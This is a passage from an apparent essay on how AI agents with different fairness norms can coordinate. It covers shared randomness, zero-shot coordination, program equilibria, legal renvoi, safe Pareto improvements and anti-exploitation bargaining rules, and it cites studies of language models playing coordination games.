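- Otherwise *q* equals exactly ½ at some value of *u* between 0 and 2. Player 2 then matches player 1 only half the time, whatever it does, and they lose at least half of what they could have earned.

So every plan loses at least ½ at some value of *u*. A shared random number removes almost all of this loss. In the contracts example, the agents could use a public random number to pick a shared cutoff between $9,000 and $11,000. Their estimates are never more than $200 apart, so the cutoff falls between them at most 10 percent of the time. The drawback is that they sometimes apply a cutoff up to $1,000 away from the one they intended. As their estimates become more accurate, they can narrow the range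 and keep both losses small.

The argument concerns the worst case. Commenters on the essay objected that players who know the likely distribution of *u* could set a fixed cutoff where few cases fall, and that the shared number helps only against an adversary who can choose *u* but can't see the number. The essay's author largely accepted this, but replied that people can have other reasons to want a guarantee for every value of *u*. For example, a developer seldom knows which deals its agent will face. The proof also assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the true value. If both agents read the same exact figure from the same document, a fixed cutoff works perfectly.

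### Taking turns between norms

Agents that expect to meet repeatedly can alternate between B and S without a coin, but they have to share a starting point and a way of counting turns. If both choose B in odd rounds and S in even rounds, they match every time. If player 1 starts with B and player 2 starts with S, they never match, and an observer could not tell them from two agents that keep copying each other's norms. At the discount factor of 0.96, player 1 averages 3.02 if both start with B and 2.98 if both start with S, so neither player has much reason to fight over which comes first if it expects the relationship to last.

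People who play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly often learn to take turns without being told to, but early tests suggested that language models don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. GPT-4 coordinated significantly better when the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

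*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if all players predict and respond in this way, they eventually play an equilibrium in every round, provided they learn to predict each other correctly. Players can meet this condition by initially giving some probability to the strategy their partner really uses. The Follow-the-Leader agents of Mu and colleagues did not do this, because neither considered that its partner might also be estimating how the other reasons. The result also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, since always choosing B and taking turns both satisfy it.

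Models differed widely in other tests. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose opposite options in the first round of a repeated game of this type. By the last round, Llama was still largely uncoordinated, GPT-4o was moderately coordinated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had started better, was coordinating almost perfectly. Near-perfect coordination doesn't necessarily mean that the agents took turns, because a pair can also match every time by always choosing one side's favourite.

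In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents playing the same kind of game coordinated less when they could send each other messages than when they couldn't. However, the researchers ran fewer trials of this game than they had planned.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest test, in which 25 models played 38 games, including two versions of Bach or Stravinsky. Coordination rates across all the coordination games ranged from 62 to 85 percent. These rates varied little between developers, unlike the models' willingness to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced.

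Affonso also tested the Nash demand game, where an equal split is the obvious focal point. The Anthropic models demanded only 32 to 41 percent of the total. Two agents making demands in that range would leave 18 to 36 percent unclaimed, and both would have conceded without any prior dispute over norms.

### When agents carry different rules

Each of the four rules depends on both agents using it, and separately designed agents may use different ones. Suppose the manufacturer's agent takes turns, starting with B, and the shipping firm's agent follows a public coin. They choose the same norm half the time. If one uses a ranking with the utilitarian norm first and the other looks for equal payoffs, they never choose the same norm. Their developers wanted to avoid a dispute about norms, but the agents now disagree about how to choose one.

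Researchers have studied this difficulty as zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two agents each pull a lever and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but a partner from another training run is equally likely to have settled on any of them, so the two match one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one with a different reward.

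Their method, other-play, finds such choices by training each agent to do well with partners whose labels it can't rely on. During training, the method randomly relabels each agent's options in ways that leave the game itself unchanged. If π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, *g*₁ and *g*₂ the random relabellings, and *J* the reward, other-play maximises

average of *J*(*g*₁π₁, *g*₂π₂) over all *g*₁ and *g*₂.

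An agent that always pulls one of the nine good levers scores badly on this measure because relabelling makes its choice random.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned the problem into a formal one.

1. Take a game in which both players receive the same reward.
2. Give each developer a copy of the game with randomly chosen labels.
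3. Each developer uses the same learning algorithm to train a pair of agents, then keeps only one of them.
4. Put the agents they kept together and measure the reward.

The task is to find the learning algorithm with the highest expected reward. Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play does not always solve it, using a game with two levers and two rounds. The agents earn 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. Because the levers have no labels, the agents can only choose at random in the first round. After a match, they can both repeat their actions or both switch, which is the choice Goyal and Janssen described. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, and either counts as a solution under other-play. But if one agent learns to repeat and the other to switch, they average −0.5.

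The proposed solution is other-play with tie-breaking. Each developer trains several policies with other-play, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The score comes from a neural network with random weights, which turns a record of play into an arbitrary number. Both developers generate the weights from the same starting number, or seed, so their networks are identical. They also rewrite the records to remove any trace of the labels, for example by replacing the first action that appears with 0 and the next new one with 1. Two developers who have found the same policies will then rank them in the same order.

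Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for the formal problem, and that no developer can raise the reward by abandoning it if the others keep using it. They tested it on the two-lever game and a second small game, having it choose among up to 32 trained policies at a time. Agents from separate training runs came close to the best possible reward in both games, while agents trained with plain other-play often clashed.

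They still find the method unsatisfactory, because the original problem was to coordinate without arbitrary agreements made in advance. Developers who can agree on a seed could often agree on the choice itself. A tie-breaker might be reasonable if a central authority recommended one seed for many different games, or if developers all shared a natural preference, such as one for simple plans, which would favour repeating over switching. In other cases, no tie-breaker seems reasonable. In the second game, the best policies have one particular agent change its lever after a mismatch, but nothing in the game makes one agent the obvious choice. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random again, although this gives a lower reward. They propose a new version of the problem, in which developers can share general ideas but not seeds, settings or code, and admit that the line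 between an idea and a detail is vague.

Their games also leave out the conflict of interest, because both players receive the same reward and no developer cares which seed they use. In the running example, a random seed might rank either B or S higher, so if the manufacturer's developer could propose the seed, it could try several and propose one that ranked B first. To prevent this, the developers would have to fix the seed before either knew which games it would decide, or generate it together as they would a public coin. They would still have to agree on which norms to score. Agents whose rules turn out to conflict can still switch at random, which requires much less prior agreement.

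### Why goodwill doesn't break ties

Even well-intentioned agents can need a tie-breaking rule. Istrate analyses "Kantian" agents, which choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it. Such agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in other games more than one action can pass this test. In one of Istrate's games, both players get 5 if they both choose the first of two actions or both choose the second. If one player chooses the first and the other chooses the second, one gets 1 and the other gets 2, which is worse for both than any other outcome in the game. Both players have followed their own standard, but they cannot use it to choose between the two actions.

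The loss grows quickly with the number of players and options. If *k* players each choose at random among *r* equally good actions, and earn something only when all their choices match, they match with probability 1/*r*^(*k*−1). On average, two players with two actions lose half of what they could have earned, and three players with four actions lose 94 percent. Istrate proves that the possible payoff can be up to *r*^(*k*−1) times what players get when they choose independently among the best actions.

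In the running example, the Kantian test returns the players to their original dispute without even producing a tie. If both choose the same action, player 1 does best with B and player 2 with S. Istrate points out that the idea makes most sense in symmetric games, and argues that a more general definition of Kantian behaviour has to include correlated randomness, such as a coin toss shared by all the players.

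## Agents that read each other's rules

So far the agents have had to guess how a partner would choose, or share a rule beforehand. Software agents can instead show each other their code before they act. Game theorists study this in program games, also called open-source games, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses to test language models. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and returns an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

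Being able to read each other's code doesn't by itself settle which norm the agents will use. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium in the program game, because a player can submit a program that ignores its partner's code and always takes the same action. In the running example, two programs that always choose B are in equilibrium, and so are two that always choose S. Reading code also adds new equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a 2004 theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz, which shows that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, provided each player gets more than a hostile partner could hold it to. The players therefore have more agreements to choose from than before, and they still disagree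 about which is best.

### Rules that refer only to each other

Suppose both developers write "follow the partner's norm" and let each agent read its partner's code to find that norm. Player 1 reads player 2's code and finds the same instruction, which refers it back to its own code. Neither program contains B, S or any way to choose between them, so even someone who read both could not predict what the players would do. If player 1 instead runs player 2's program to see what it chooses, that program runs player 1's, which runs player 2's again, and the simulation never ends.

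"Follow the partner's norm" is a higher-order norm, meaning a norm about how to choose or change norms, unlike an ordinary norm such as "always choose B". Stastny and colleagues define a higher-order norm as one whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. Another example is "if the norms differ, the buyer's agent adopts the seller's". Agents can disagree about higher-order norms, for example when they carry different tie-breaking rules. Two agents that both defer follow the same higher-order norm, but it fails because it gives an answer only if the partner follows a different one.

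If developers add a further norm for choosing among higher-order norms, and that norm also defers to the partner, the same circularity recurs one level up. At some level, at least one agent needs a rule that refers to something other than its partner's rule.

### How courts stop the loop

Courts have had the same problem since the nineteenth century. When a case involves two countries, a court uses its own choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law applies. If they select foreign law, the foreign country's choice-of-law rules may refer the case back. Lawyers call this *renvoi*, French for "sending back". Siehr's encyclopedia entry *Renvoi* (2012) traces the academic debate to the estate of Xavier Forgo, a Bavarian citizen who died in France. The French rules selected Bavarian law, and the Bavarian rules selected the law of his last home, France. In 1882 France's highest court accepted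 the reference back and applied French inheritance law. If it had applied the French choice-of-law rules again, they would have sent the case back to Bavarian law, and so on.

*Resolving Renvoi* (Roosevelt, 2005) distinguishes two forms of the circle. In the first, the plaintiff wins under each state's law if she would win under the other's. She could consistently win under both or lose under both, so the definition is incomplete. In the second, each state's law is that the other state's law applies. The answer changes with every step, which makes this form a paradox. Two agents that each "choose whatever the partner chooses" have an incomplete definition, since (B, B) and (S, S) both fit. Agents that copy each other's last norm round after round are closer to the paradox, because each round reverses the one before.

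Legal systems stop the loop in different ways:

- Greek courts reject renvoi. They apply the foreign country's substantive law, such as its rules on who inherits, and ignore its choice-of-law rules.
- German and Austrian courts accept a reference back and then stop. If foreign law refers a case back to Germany, the court applies German substantive law, as the European Judicial Network's *Which country's law applies?* explains.
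- English courts have tried to decide the case as the foreign court would, which works only if the foreign court stops the loop itself.

To compare these methods, suppose that country A's choice-of-law rules select B's law, country B's rules select A's law, and an heir could sue in either country.

| Method in A | Method in B | Law applied by A's court | Law applied by B's court |
|---|---|---|---|
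| Greek | Greek | B's | A's |
| German | German | A's | B's |
| English | English | No answer | No answer |
| German | Greek | A's | A's |
| English | Greek | A's | A's |
| English | German | B's | B's |

The courts reach the same result only if they use different methods. Siehr makes the same point about deferring to foreign law: "only one country is allowed to be so polite." If both courts use the Greek method, each applies the other's law, and if both use the German method, each applies its own. Judges can accept either result because a court decides its case alone and needs only a way to stop going back and forth between the two laws. Two agents fail in both cases because they have to name the same contract.

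The European Union avoids the loop for contracts by giving its members the same choice-of-law rules, so they all select the same country's law. Members also don't follow a reference back, because Article 20 of the Rome I Regulation, headed *Exclusion of renvoi*, limits a reference to a country's law to that country's substantive rules.

Article 34 of the EU's Succession Regulation, headed *Renvoi*, applies when the law of a country outside the system refers an inheritance case to another country's law. A court may follow that reference only if it leads to the law of a member state or of another outside country that would apply its own law. Agents could use a similar rule and adopt a partner's norm only if the partner would keep it. But if both used this rule, they would still have to settle which one keeps its norm, since either could.

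Roosevelt's own solution is to separate the question of whether a state's law gives someone a right from the question of which right has priority when two states' rights conflict. Each state has the final word on whether its own law gives someone a right, but not on whether another state's law does. When rights conflict, the court follows its own state's priority rule. This creates no loop even if each state's rule favours the other state's rights, because the rule refers to those rights and not to the other state's priority rule. For agents, this would mean adopting the norm the partner started with, not the one it ends up with. Each agent could then always work out what to do, but two agents with this rule would swap norms.

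### Programs that sometimes act without looking

The simplest programs avoid the loop by comparing text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise, so two copies cooperate without running each other. But as Cooper and colleagues note, if someone else writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect on each other. Other programs cooperate if they can prove that the partner will, but such a proof may be impossible when the partner is a large neural network.

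*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that can run its partner's code without looping forever. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without consulting the partner. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that result, so both players cooperate.

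Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, except that the program copies a simulated move. A small drawback, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out, is that the program cooperates with probability ε even with a partner that always defects.

The method doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, so with ε at 0.05 each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how long the chain of simulations will be. Each simulated program receives a shorter part of the sequence, so the chain eventually ends.

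### Which norm to start from

A program that acts without consulting its partner has an obvious cooperative action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not when it must choose which norm to follow. Suppose each program in the running example follows its starting norm with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs its partner and copies the result. Player 1 starts from the utilitarian norm, which selects B.

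| Player 2's program | Random numbers | How often they match |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the utilitarian norm | Separate or shared | Always, on B |
| Has no starting norm and always copies | Separate | Always, on B |
| Starts from the egalitarian norm | Separate | Just under half the time |
| Starts from the egalitarian norm | Shared | Never |

If player 2 has no starting norm, the chain can end only at player 1's, so the two always agree. Only one program needs a starting norm for them to agree, just as only one court needs to stop the loop.

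If the starting norms differ and the players draw separate random numbers, each player runs its own chain, which is about equally likely to end at either norm, so the result is almost the same as if each player had privately tossed a coin.

Sharing the random numbers makes matters worse, because both chains then have the same length. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as simulating a repeated game. If the rule is to copy the partner's last choice, the simulated game alternates between norms, as in the running example, and the players act on whichever mismatched round it stops at.

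The players could instead use a shared random number to choose the starting norm. They would always match, but they could also do so by following the number directly, without reading any code. Grounding is more useful against a partner with a fixed norm. Against a program that always chooses S, a program that starts from B matches 95 percent of the time, without knowing its partner's norm beforehand. Grounding ends the regress, but two adaptive agents still need a common starting norm, or an agreement that only one of them will have a starting norm.

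### Repairing the outcome instead of the norms

According to Roosevelt, the legal scholar Larry Kramer would let a court apply its own state's law when each state's rules defer to the other's and doing so would leave both states better off. Roosevelt doubts that a court may set aside its own state's rule in this way. Developers do not face this problem because they can write the exception into an agent's program.

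A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever the original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. They could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither side's prospects get worse, and both avoid the losses from fighting. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and that neither loses bargaining power.

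One special case is a surrogate goal, which protects an agent against threats. The agent's owner makes it care as much about a substitute threat as about the one that would do real harm, so that a threat does less damage if it is carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries this with language models and notes that the other side has to believe the change is real.

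For agents that may fail to match, DiGiovanni and colleagues use renegotiation programs. Each has a default program, which can follow any norm, and a repair function, which assigns to every outcome another that is at least as good for both players. The program works as follows:

1. It reads the partner's code to check that the partner is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default program.
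2. If so, it works out the default outcome, which is what the two default programs would do when paired with each other.
3. It applies both players' repair functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions name the same outcome, it plays its part of it.
5. If they name different ones, it plays its default action.

An efficient default outcome stays as it is.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. The payoffs are (3, 1) if both choose Slot 1, (1, 3) if both choose Slot 2, (1, 1) if both choose Slot 3, and (0, 0) if they choose different slots. Each assistant can read the other's code, but only after both developers have submitted their programs. If each developer expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot unless its partner is certain to insist on a different one, the best reply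 is a program that always insists on its own favourite. Both developers submit such a program, and their principals never meet.

The developers could also make the opposite mistake. If each expects the other to insist, each submits a program that always accepts the other's favourite, and the assistants again choose different slots. We assume that both repair functions send every mismatch to Slot 3.

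| Default choices | Payoffs without repair | Payoffs with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist (Slot 1, Slot 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both yield (Slot 2, Slot 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

The repair works in both cases because it depends only on the outcome, so the agents don't have to work out whether they failed through stubbornness or courtesy. They also lose no rounds, because they calculate the failure in advance. The same method would repair a double concession. If two agents would each claim only 40 of 100 units, both functions could return (50, 50).

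Slot 3 is a poor compromise, though. If both repair functions specified a shared coin toss between Slots 1 and 2, each side would get 2 on average.

A player loses nothing by adding a repair function, provided its partner doesn't treat it worse for having one. If the partner has no repair function or names a different improvement, both players do what they would have done anyway. If both name the same improvement, neither is worse off. From this, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be willing to use some repair function, but not that both will use the same one. In the running example, if the utilitarian's function sends every mismatch to B and the egalitarian's sends every mismatch to S, both players still get nothing.

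### A guaranteed minimum

To make agreement on a repair more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of improvements instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a selection function shared by both programs picks an outcome from the overlap. No other outcome in the overlap is better for both players than the one picked. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

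In the Scheduling Game, player 1 could accept (3, 1) and everything that is no better than (3, 1) for either player. If player 2 accepts only (1, 3) and everything no better than that for either player, both sets include (1, 1). If player 2 would also accept (3, 1), player 1 can get its favourite outcome. Accepting a set of outcomes therefore gives player 1 a fallback without ruling out its favourite.

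The set also has to depend on the partner's program. Suppose the players would otherwise have settled on (1.5, 0.5), a lottery in which they meet in Slot 1 half the time. If player 1 had added (1, 1) to its set regardless of its partner, the selection function might have chosen (1, 1) instead, and player 1 would have lost 0.5. Player 1 can avoid this by adding (1, 1) only against partners with which it would otherwise get 1 or less.

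DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with such conditional sets, each player can get at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. They call the pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

| Game | Ends of the Pareto frontier | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Running example | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Dividing 100 units | (100, 0) and (0, 100) | (0, 0) |

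The running example shows how the proof works. Starting from (0, 0), player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2, which is the line from (2, 1) to (4, 1). These outcomes give player 2 exactly its minimum, so player 2 has no reason to become more demanding in response. Player 2 likewise adds the outcomes that give player 1 exactly 2 and itself at least 1, which is the line from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The lines cross at (2, 1), which the players can reach with a shared lottery that selects B, S or no deal with equal probability.

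A total of 3 is better than nothing but well below the 4 or 5 the players would get by agreeing on S or B. A double concession over payoffs would give them at least as much, so the guarantee adds nothing for agents that have already made one. It also does not beat random switching in a long relationship, where fair coins gave the players about 2.77 and 1.38 per round. It is more valuable in a single meeting, where separate coin tosses average only 1.5 and 0.75.

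When two agents divide 100 units, the guarantee gives neither any protection. One efficient division gives everything to player 1 and another gives everything to player 2, so each player's guaranteed minimum is zero, the same as if the talks fail. This is true even though both agents' norms would give each side at least 40, because the minimum depends on which divisions are possible, not on which ones the agents consider fair. A marketplace could raise each player's minimum to 40 by allowing only divisions between 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. The agents may still repair a failed division without such a limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

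DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no higher minimum holds in general. In their proof, the programs renegotiate over many rounds, and both players gain in every round. If each player expects its partner to accept almost any terms in the last round, each offers as little as it can until the end. In the running example, ten rounds that each add 0.01 to both payoffs would take the players from (2, 1) only to (2.1, 1.1).

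### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to an idealised setting:

- Each player can read the other's source code exactly and check that it has the required structure.
- Both know all the payoffs.
- Both submit their programs at the same time, and every program finishes when it runs against any other.
- Lotteries or other intermediate actions let the players reach the payoffs between the basic outcomes.
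- Both use the same selection function. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as its current choice, its new choice must be at least as good for both too.
- Neither player expects its partner to punish it for renegotiating, or for accepting the extra outcomes that secure the minimum.
- A player that expects to do equally well with or without those extra outcomes includes them.

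Requiring every program to finish rules out the regress by assumption. Two programs that only copy each other could not use the repair, because they would never finish working out the default outcome. At least one would need a starting norm.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which selection function they share, because any outcome they could reach with one function they could also reach with any other by changing the sets they accept. They still have to pick the same function, which is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language.

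The assumption about punishment is harder to judge. It is plausible for a partner that gains from the repair and loses nothing, but a developer might still want its agent to look unwilling to compromise. The theorem also takes each player's expectations about its partner as given, but people who know about the repair might write different default programs. In the Scheduling Game without repair, a player facing an insistent partner gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. If the repair sends every mismatch to Slot 3, the player gets 1 either way, and insisting still earns 3 against a partner that yields. Both developers then have reason to make their agents insist, and each side could end up with 1 every time. That is slightly more than the average of 0.75 each in the mixed equilibrium between Slots 1 and 2, but half of what they would average with a shared coin toss.

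Reading source code exactly is also hard for today's agents. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. A partner could read the prompt but could not be sure the model would follow it. A firm may also not want a competitor to see the worst terms it would accept. A marketplace that both firms trust could hold the two programs, run the comparison itself and announce only the result. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two other approximations: smart contracts that carry out a transaction depending on the terms of other contracts, and climate laws that bind a country only if other countries pass matching ones.

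## Why each side would rather let the other adapt

Most of these remedies need agents that are willing to follow more than one norm, and a partner can exploit that willingness. As Stastny and colleagues point out, an agent that accepts both the utilitarian norm and an inequity-averse one will follow the inequity-averse norm if its partner accepts nothing else. In the running example, a flexible player 1 that meets a committed egalitarian settles on S and gets 2 per round, less than the 3 it would average if both players were flexible. An agent that tries to guess its partner's norm and conform to it can be exploited in the same way.

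Stastny and colleagues also claim that neither side ends up worse off when an agent accepts an additional norm. This is true if the partner is rigid, because the alternative is no deal. But if the partner is already flexible, player 1 can end up worse off by accepting another norm than by keeping to the utilitarian norm and waiting for player 2 to accept it.

### The advantage of switching less

An agent can benefit from being only partly rigid. If player 2 tosses a fair coin after each mismatch to decide whether to switch, the chance of a match in the next round is one half whatever player 1 does, so player 1 can switch less often without causing any delay. If player 1 switches with probability 0.1, the next round produces a match on its own norm, B, with probability 0.45 and on player 2's norm, S, with probability 0.05, so 90 percent of matches in that round are on B. Over a whole negotiation,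 83 percent of matches are on B, because both players occasionally switch at once and continue with each other's norms.

In the table, the players begin with a mismatch, each following its own norm, and the discount factor is again 0.96.

| Player 1's switching probability | Player 2's switching probability | Average wait in rounds | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.38 |
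| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.39 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.82 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | No end | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 has the same reason to hold back. If both switch with probability 0.1, their chance of matching falls to 0.18 per round, and both earn less than they would by tossing fair coins. An agent whose partner switches this rarely does better still by never switching. So although random switching stops two agents from endlessly swapping norms, it also gives each a reason to keep its current norm. Switching at once becomes the better choice only when the partner's switching probability is below about 0.04. If both switch that rarely, they take about 13 rounds on average to match and lose 35 percent of the value of immediate agreement.

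Developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to make an agent flexible. In the running example, an agent that never switches earns more than one that tosses fair coins if over two thirds of the agents on the other side toss coins. A balance at that threshold is unstable. If slightly more than a third of the manufacturers' agents are rigid, the shipping firms do better with flexible agents, which makes rigidity more profitable for the manufacturers. One side could end up always adapting, as in the unfair role conventions that O'Connor describes.

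### Firm agents against learners

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) found this pattern in simulations of Battle of the Sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky). Some of their agents learned by trial and error. Others knew the payoffs from the start and followed a fixed strategy, standing in for well-informed people. The informed agents got their preferred outcome against every kind of learner, but when two of them played each other, both got nothing.

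*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that a language model can also learn to exploit a partner's learning. The researchers used a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. When two copies learned to play repeated Chicken independently, every run settled into one of the game's two equilibria, where one player swerves and the other goes straight. The researchers then replaced one copy with a "shaper", which saw a running tally of past outcomes and updated itself once for every five updates by its partner. The shaper learned to steer its partner towards outcomes that favoured itself. The partner treated the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings, the same mistake a copier makes.

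People partly protect themselves against this by conceding more when the other side does. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of language-model agents in a foraging task with nine levels of risk and reward. The people adjusted in response to each other's adjustments. The agents took some account of their partner's preferences but showed no detectable reciprocity. The cautious partner shifted more than the bold one in agent pairs, but less in human pairs. The task did not involve rival fairness norms, but a negotiating agent that concedes whether or not its partner does would be easy to exploit.

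### How well can unexploitable agents do?

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues argue that agents can't be fully robust to other norms without being exploitable. They claim that when two players follow different norms that are both equilibria, such as B and S in the running example, each player gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two norms, which here gives (2, 1). They reason that if a player got more than this, it would have had a reason to deviate from one of the equilibria, which would then not be an equilibrium.

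This argument proves only part of the bound. If player 2 follows the egalitarian norm, player 1 can't do better than to follow it too, so player 1 gets at most 2. If player 1 follows the utilitarian norm, player 2 likewise gets at most 1. So in equilibrium, each player gets at most its payoff under the norm its partner follows. That is the lower of its two payoffs only if each player follows the norm that favours itself.

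When each player follows the other's norm, B and S being equilibria only guarantees that player 1 gets at most 4 and player 2 at most 2. These are their higher payoffs, so the bound of (2, 1) can fail. Suppose that when player 1 names S and player 2 names B, they manage a small deal worth (2.5, 1.25). B and S are still equilibria, but both players now get more than the bound allows. The appendix assumes that the mismatched outcome is inefficient, but the small deal meets this condition, because choosing between B and S with a shared fair coin would give both players more, (3, 1.5) on average. Ruling out the small deal would require assuming that neither player prefers the mismatch to B or to S, which is the same as assuming the bound.

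When players favour their own norms, two agents that toss fair coins average (2.77, 1.38). This is more than the bound allows, so they can't be in equilibrium, and player 1 can exploit its partner by never switching. The trade-off does not apply to agents that share a higher-order norm. If both follow a rule of taking turns, they average about (3, 1.5) and neither gains by deviating.

Agents that can't be exploited may also fall well short of the bound. In the running example, each player punishes deviations by repeating its own choice, so two players who punish each other behave like two who insist on their own norms, and both get nothing. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues would raise their payoffs to (2, 1).

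### Accepting a worse deal only if the partner loses too

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to deal with a partner whose idea of fairness differs from one's own, without rewarding the partner for the difference. His 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, uses a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know each other's source code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation in every round gives (12, 12), which the first agent considers fair, and mutual defection in every round gives (8, 8).

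Suppose Yudkowsky's agent is offered a deal in which it cooperates in all four rounds and its partner cooperates in only three, for payoffs of (9, 14). Both would get more than 8, but the agent refuses, because if partners could see that it would accept such a deal, they would never offer a better one.

Suppose the partner sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If the first agent accepts (11, 13), it still rewards the partner for its norm, since 13 is more than 12. But it can safely accept (10, 11). The partner then gets less than it would have by agreeing to (12, 12), so it gains nothing from its norm, and both sides still get more than 8. The partner can accept (10, 11) too, because the first agent gets 10 instead of the 11 that the partner thought fair.

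Yudkowsky's general rule is to accept a deal you consider unfair only if both sides do worse than at your own fair point. Each agent prepares a list of deals that get gradually worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and lets the talks fail if it reaches the end. Unless one side's idea of fairness is extreme, they should find a deal that both accept. But the partner's loss has to be real. A buyer that gets half the quantity at an unfairly low price has lost nothing if it can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

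The example of the two agents dividing 100 units shows how harsh the rule should be. Agent 1 considers (60, 40) fair. For every unit agent 1 falls short of 60, it requires agent 2 to fall *t* units short of 40. Agent 2 applies the same rule starting from (40, 60). The last column shows what happens if agent 2 exaggerates by calling (30, 70) fair.

| Penalty *t* | Payoffs if agent 2 calls 60 fair | Payoffs if agent 2 calls 70 fair |
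|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 40 | 30, 40 |
| 0.1 | 37.8, 37.8 | 26.7, 36.7 |
| 0.5 | 20, 20 | 0, 10 |

With a penalty of 0.1, agent 2 loses 1.1 units by exaggerating, but agents that honestly disagree also lose 2.2 units each. A penalty of 0.5 deters exaggeration more strongly but leaves honest agents with half of what they would get with no penalty.

In the discussion under the post, Yudkowsky adds that the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the profit from exploitable agents. Suppose most agents consider an equal split fair, but a few will take 40 and let their partner have 60. An agent that claims 60 gains 10 units when it meets one of these few. At a penalty of 0.1, it loses 1.1 units when it meets anyone else, so claiming 60 raises its average payoff if more than 10 percent of its partners are exploitable. In this example, the break-even share equals the penalty, whatever its size.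 If everyone then claims 60, each gets 37.8 instead of 50. Agents that adopt their partner's norm are exploitable in this way, so the more of them a market contains, the larger the penalty the other agents need.

With only two fixed contracts, there is no slightly worse deal to choose, but an agent can get a similar effect by sometimes refusing. In one commenter's example, an agent that considers (12, 12) fair accepts (11, 13) with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls back on (8, 8). The partner then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by agreeing to (12, 12), while the agent averages 10.4. In the running example, player 1 could accept S with probability one half. Player 2 would then average 1, as it would under B, so it would gain nothing by insisting on S. Player 1 would also average 1, half of what it would get by always accepting S.

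### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

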